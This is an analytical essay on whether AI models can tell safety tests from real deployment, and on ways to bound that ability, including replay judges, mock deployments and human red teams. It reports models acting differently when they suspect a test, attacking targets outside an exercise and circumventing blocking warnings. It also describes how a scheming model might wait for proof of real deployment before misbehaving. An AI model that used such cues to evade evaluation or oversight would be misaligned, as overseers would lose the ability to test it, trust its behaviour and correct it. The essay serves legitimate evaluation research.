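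A judge that compared Astra's replays with the original sessions mistook the replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. If this result is treated as an AUROC of 0.574, the best advantage is between 0.08 and 0.15. OpenAI considers this comparison more informative than the 0.76% figure, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be worse than Astra at noticing flaws in a simulation. Even an advantage of 0.08 is more than 50 times either rate of serious misbehaviour that OpenAI was trying to measure (0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol).

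OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model voiced awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but silent awareness could, because this filter can't remove it.

A later OpenAI study comes closest to measuring the behaviour gap directly. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the work, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared a test of whether models respect a warning that blocks part of their task with similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.Elementary use of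 these mentions to tell test cases from real ones would therefore give an advantage of at least 0.335 for every model.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Models that made this wrong guess may have treated the warning itself as the malicious instruction. The guesses may not have caused the difference, since a strange-looking warning could lead a model both to guess wrong and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only approximately match the tests to real cases.

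In this test, the models looked less safe than they were in similar real work, which is the opposite of the usual worry about awareness. Awareness also complicates comparisons between models. On the version of the test in the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If Astra is better at guessing what the test measures, part of that improvement may not carry over to deployment.

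### Taking real use for a test

A model mentioned being evaluated in up to 23.5% of the cases of real use that Hsu and Arnesen examined. These cases all involved a barrier, which may have made them look like tests. Such thoughts are much rarer in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's metagaming study confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. That study used different models and a check by human reviewers. The model did not show that it knew it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

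A model can find reality implausible because its knowledge is out of date. Hobbhahn describes models that took the correct date as evidence of a test, and one that refused to believe a newer OpenAI model existed because it expected the next one to have a different name. Apollo had to adapt its scenarios to such false beliefs, but developers can't do the same for deployment because the date there will always be the real one.

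Mistaking a real situation for a simulation is dangerous if a model is more careless when it thinks nothing is real. Suppose a model makes this mistake in 1% of real situations, and does something harmful in 10% of the situations it believes are simulated but never otherwise. It will then cause harm in 0.1% of real situations, or 1,000 in every million.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute raise this possibility for Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about real situations. But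 according to the institute's findings, as OpenAI presents them, models from other developers wrongly stated in earlier security incidents that parts of the environment were simulated, then took actions outside their assigned scope. The institute is running further experiments to find out how much believing that an environment is simulated influences Astra.

More realistic tests would not stop a model from making this mistake. A model that can't distinguish tests from deployment may still believe that some of each are simulated, though the resulting failures would then be as common in tests as in deployment.

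## Estimating detectability before a model is deployed

A model's advantage compares its guesses on tests with its guesses on real inputs. Developers want to know this advantage before release, when the new model has received no real inputs. For single messages, they can mostly solve this problem by replaying an earlier model's traffic. Replay doesn't work as well for an agent, because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. To find out what an agent would see in deployment, someone has to let it act on live systems. Williams and colleagues point out that the harms developers want to forecast, such as leaks of sensitive information, could then happen during the evaluation.

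Developers shouldn't deploy a model until they have evidence that it won't misbehave when it recognises deployment, but they can't directly observe whether it recognises deployment until they deploy it.

Indirect measures have the same problem. Researchers can count a model's remarks about testing or read its activations with a probe, but they need examples of that model in deployment to check that either measure works. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions testing in safety evaluations and on deployment prompts. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to trick the model out of its restrictions. This is mildly reassuring about the tests, but the report warns that a model's silence isn't evidence that it is unaware.

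### The safe-to-dangerous shift

According to an argument published online in 2026, one difference between tests and deployment, the "safe-to-dangerous shift", will remain however realistic the tests become. Evaluators have to stop an untrusted model from doing harm, so they limit what its actions can do. But a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to cause harm.

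A model can exploit even a tiny advantage at telling evaluations from deployment. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is sure that no test could have produced what it sees, and when misbehaving would achieve something.

An agent might also be able to check whether its actions have real effects, for example by renting a server, running a long calculation on it and checking the answer. Evaluators who faked the server would have to do the calculation themselves. They could let the agent rent a real server, which is fairly harmless, but each real power they grant makes the test less safe as well as more convincing.

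The argument shows that a difference exists, but not that a particular model can find it. A model can't detect its power to cause harm until some consequence of that power reaches it as an input, and a model that only answers a single question may never receive such an input. The difference is also a matter of degree, so a developer could first release a model with very limited powers and extend them gradually, making each step resemble the previous one. The model could still wait until the last step to cause harm.

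A model that waits also has to keep its plan through many tests, during which researchers might find it in the model's activations. But training could instead produce a simple habit, such as behaving worse whenever a live payment system is present. This would have the same effect without any reasoning about tests, so there would be no plan for researchers to find.

### The problem of time

Deployment also leaves traces that build up. A model's first real input may look almost exactly like its last test input, because the world hasn't yet reacted to the release. A year later, people will have written news stories about the model and used it to write software. A model could behave well until it finds enough of this evidence that it was released long ago.

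Comparing tests with deployment on release day would not reveal this problem. For example, if evaluators never set the date in their tests a year ahead, the model could tell that any input convincingly showing a date that late is real. Evaluators can easily change the date, but they would struggle to invent a consistent year of news and software updates to match.

After release, developers can repeat the measurement using the model's own traffic, so the problem is no longer circular. But by then they will have accepted the risk of deployment, and a model that is still waiting to misbehave will look safe in the new data too.

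### Why a robust measure would be so valuable

The same argument is a reason to expect measuring realism to be hard. Suppose developers had a measure that stayed accurate even when they optimised their tests against it. They could revise the tests until the model could no longer recognise them, then use the same environments for training. A model that would misbehave in deployment would also misbehave in training, and the developers could penalise every bad action they could identify, except those too rare to come up in training.

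A robust measure of realism would go far towards solving inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to adopt the goals its developers train it towards instead of only appearing to. Nobody has solved this problem for highly capable models, so such a measure is probably hard to build.

The argument is a reason for pessimism rather than a proof, and it applies only to a measure that stays accurate when developers optimise a test suite against it. Developers who want to know whether an existing suite is recognisable, and won't use the result to tune it, can use a weaker measure. But most work on realism does involve tuning.

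### Mock deployments

The simplest reply to the circular problem is to check whether the model can distinguish a test from a mock deployment, but this may fail because the mock deployment must also be safe, which makes it another test. A capable model could recognise both as tests, behave identically in both, and misbehave only in real deployment.

The arithmetic of advantage shows what is missing. For any one distinguisher,

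advantage(test, real) ≤ advantage(test, mock) + advantage(mock, real)

The experiment measures only the first term on the right. Suppose a model would classify 95% of tests, 93% of mock deployments and 15% of real inputs as tests. The experiment would measure an advantage of 0.02, but the advantage that matters, between tests and real inputs, is 0.80.

The mock experiment would be informative if evaluators could show that the mock task is no harder than the real one. They could make it easier, for example by leaving in clues they removed from the actual tests. A model that fails the easier task should also fail the harder one. But evaluators can't tell which task is easier unless they know what clues real deployment contains. A single overlooked clue, such as a date that no test used, could make the real task trivial even if the mock task is difficult.

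The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* avoids part of this problem by using another model's real deployment. The judge that did best on ordinary coding sessions was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released. This gives an estimate before Opus 4.5's release, but the snapshot only read the sessions, so the result doesn't show what it would have detected if it could have chosen its own commands.

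Counting how often models remark that they may be in a test can give the wrong ranking of their ability to detect tests. In the study's sabotage tests, with reasoning switched on, such remarks appeared in 17.1% of cases for the snapshot and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, the snapshot was 2–3% more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 in some settings at distinguishing tests from deployment.

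Even with real transcripts to compare against, the estimate depends on whether judges see transcripts one at a time or in pairs. Anthropic's realism win rate comes from showing judges pairs. In *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, judges also scored transcripts one at a time. No simulated transcript scored higher than any real one, which would imply a win rate of 0%. In pairs, simulated transcripts won significantly more often, especially with Sonnet as the judge. The order within a pair also affected the verdict. An evaluator who used only pairs could therefore think that tests are much harder to detect than they are.

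Another suggestion is to build a series of tests that range from obvious to very realistic, and note where the model stops recognising them. A model that claimed not to recognise the obvious ones would reveal that it was lying. But a more careful model could admit to recognising the obvious tests and pretend to be fooled by the rest.

### Human red teams as an upper bound

A follow-up to the 2026 argument proposes using people in place of the untrusted model. Evaluators limit an AI agent's power because they don't trust it. If they trust a group of people, they can give them real power and see whether they notice the difference. The procedure would go roughly like this:

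1. Evaluators build proxy tests, based closely on the real evaluations but adapted so that people can work in them.
2. They also set up proxy deployments, which are dangerous in the way that real deployments are. The people in them can use coding tools, submit jobs to a computing cluster and explore the internet.
3. A red team of trusted people, with help from AI where that is safe, explores both kinds of environment and tries to work out which is which. They might check whether a tool's results are realistic, for instance.
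4. The evaluators label each transcript with the correct answer and fine-tune a classifier on some of them. The classifier is a language model with an added output that says "test" or "deployment".
5. They measure how well the people and the classifier do on environments that were not part of the training.

If the people and the classifier both fail, a model of no more than expert ability would probably fail too.

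Detection takes two skills, so the proposal divides the work between people and a classifier. People do the exploring because leaving it to an untrusted model would be dangerous. The classifier weighs the evidence because language models, unlike people, can infer a surprising amount about a text's source from a short passage. The model might lie if simply asked for its opinion, so it is fine-tuned against the true labels. According to the proposal, an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to subvert this training. The classifier takes no actions, so training it is safe.

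The proposal's goal is an upper bound on detectability rather than a best guess, because evaluators could more safely use a bound to improve their tests. It covers only models up to about the level of human experts. Its proposers think such models are capable enough to help develop safe ways to control more powerful AI, for instance by monitoring the work of untrusted models. They expect sufficiently superhuman systems to recognise tests, and they don't think anyone could bound how reliably without substantial progress on alignment. Nobody seems to have published results from a full trial of the scheme.

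### How close the proxies need to be

The inference works only if the red team is at least as good at the task as the model and its task resembles the model's. The resemblance can be imperfect. A scheming model can search for and exploit differences between tests and deployment, but it gains nothing from differences between the red team's task and its own, so those mostly add noise.

Some differences between people and language models make the bound too high, which is the safe direction. People notice how long they wait for a reply, so they might recognise a simulated user who answers too quickly. A language model usually sees only the text, although an agent could read a system clock or a program log. People may also know about events after the model's training ended, such as a company retiring a software package yesterday.

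Evaluators could ask the people distinguishing evaluations from deployment to explain their reasoning to a judge. The judge would tell them to disregard clues that the model couldn't use. This would help only a little, because people can't forget a clue after seeing it. It also wouldn't work for a trained classifier, which can't follow an instruction to ignore a clue.

A difference would be dangerous if it gave the model a strategy the people don't have. Ruling that out requires a convincing argument about everything the model might try, which is hard to make.

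### Cheaper ways to estimate detectability

The follow-up compares four ways of collecting the evidence:

| Method | Strength of the evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on prompts alone | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| Use transcripts from a weaker model that is already deployed | Stronger | Slightly risky | Quite cheap |
| Human red team | An upper bound | Safe | Expensive |
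| Let the untrusted model explore a real deployment | The true answer | Maximum risk | Quite cheap |

The prompt classifier is useful for discarding bad tests early. Williams and colleagues read a detector's reasoning about traditional tests and found that it seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Finding these doesn't require a red team. But a low score is only weak evidence that an agent won't recognise the test, because an agent can look for more clues. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent inferred from the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of the institute's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

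Transcripts from a released model also include the results of real actions, because its developer has already accepted the risk of letting it act, whether or not anyone trusts it. One concern in the follow-up is that released models don't try hard to detect tests. Evaluators could prompt them to try, as a reader of the proposal suggested. That seems worth doing, but a weaker model may still not think of the checks that a stronger one would make.

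Each observation by the human red team may take an expert a long time. Suppose the team completes 100 proxy tests and 100 proxy deployments, one per working day, and says "test" in 60% of the tests and 45% of the deployments. Its advantage is 0.15, but the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the true figure could be 0.29. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 37,000 sessions, or roughly 170 years of work for one person. Classifiers could save time by filtering out bad tests first, but they can't replace the sessions. A red team of realistic size could show that tests are not easily recognisable, but its result would be far too imprecise to use in the transfer bound for a rare and severe harm.

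### Where the bound could fail

The proposal's main gap, according to its proposers, is that the people may explore less well than the model. The classifier sees a transcript only after the people have chosen every action in it. A model might notice something odd in a file that a person would miss, and know which file to open next. The proposers have no strong evidence on whether language models can use their inferences to guide exploration like this. The red team could partly compensate by working in rounds, with people consulting the previous round's classifier as they explore.

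Existing comparisons between people and models cover only reading transcripts. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, the best model in the 2025 study by Needham and co-authors did worse than a simple human baseline, but models have improved since. An earlier project, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, found an average correlation of 0.8 between people's and models' ratings of a scenario's realism. People and models therefore seem to respond to many of the same cues. But the people often disagreed with one another, and the correlation leaves about a third of the variation in ratings unexplained.

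The red team's AI helpers might also refuse. While working on the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a researcher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for deployment. It refused until the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even then. Deliberately poor help would be harder to notice than an open refusal, and would make the red team's bound too low.

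The classifier could also succeed by learning which tests the evaluators built. Suppose they built tests in which an agent can steal data, but none in which it can disable its monitor. The classifier could learn that any opportunity to disable a monitor means deployment. A model without information about which tests exist couldn't use this rule, so the bound would be too high. The proposed solution is to train the classifier on some kinds of test and measure it on others. But if the evaluators have published their tests, a model may have learned the rule from them, and this solution would then make the bound too low.

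Perhaps the most serious objection is that a red team might examine only a few thousand environments, whereas a popular model might handle a billion tasks. Suppose one real task in ten million is so complex that no test could imitate it. A billion tasks would include about 100 of these, but a red team that explored 1,000 real environments would have only a 0.01% chance of finding one. A model that needs to attack only once could look for such a task and wait until one arrives, which makes the regions absent from tests a more serious problem.

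Larger automated evaluations have the same problem. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, where it would have about a 10% chance of occurring. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight evaluation suites and found that current benchmarks are large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

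Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. A red team could similarly spend most of its time on the deployments that seem hardest to fake. This would make the bound much more relevant to a patient model, but someone would have to think of those deployments in advance. Conversations with earlier models won't help if the danger comes from a capability that none of those models had.

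The approach also assumes that a dangerous model is a coherent agent that keeps the same goals throughout and misbehaves when it believes it is deployed. A language model might instead act out different characters in different contexts, and a harmful one might happen to appear for the first time after release. The model wouldn't need to recognise deployment for this to happen, so a bound on its ability to do so would offer no protection.
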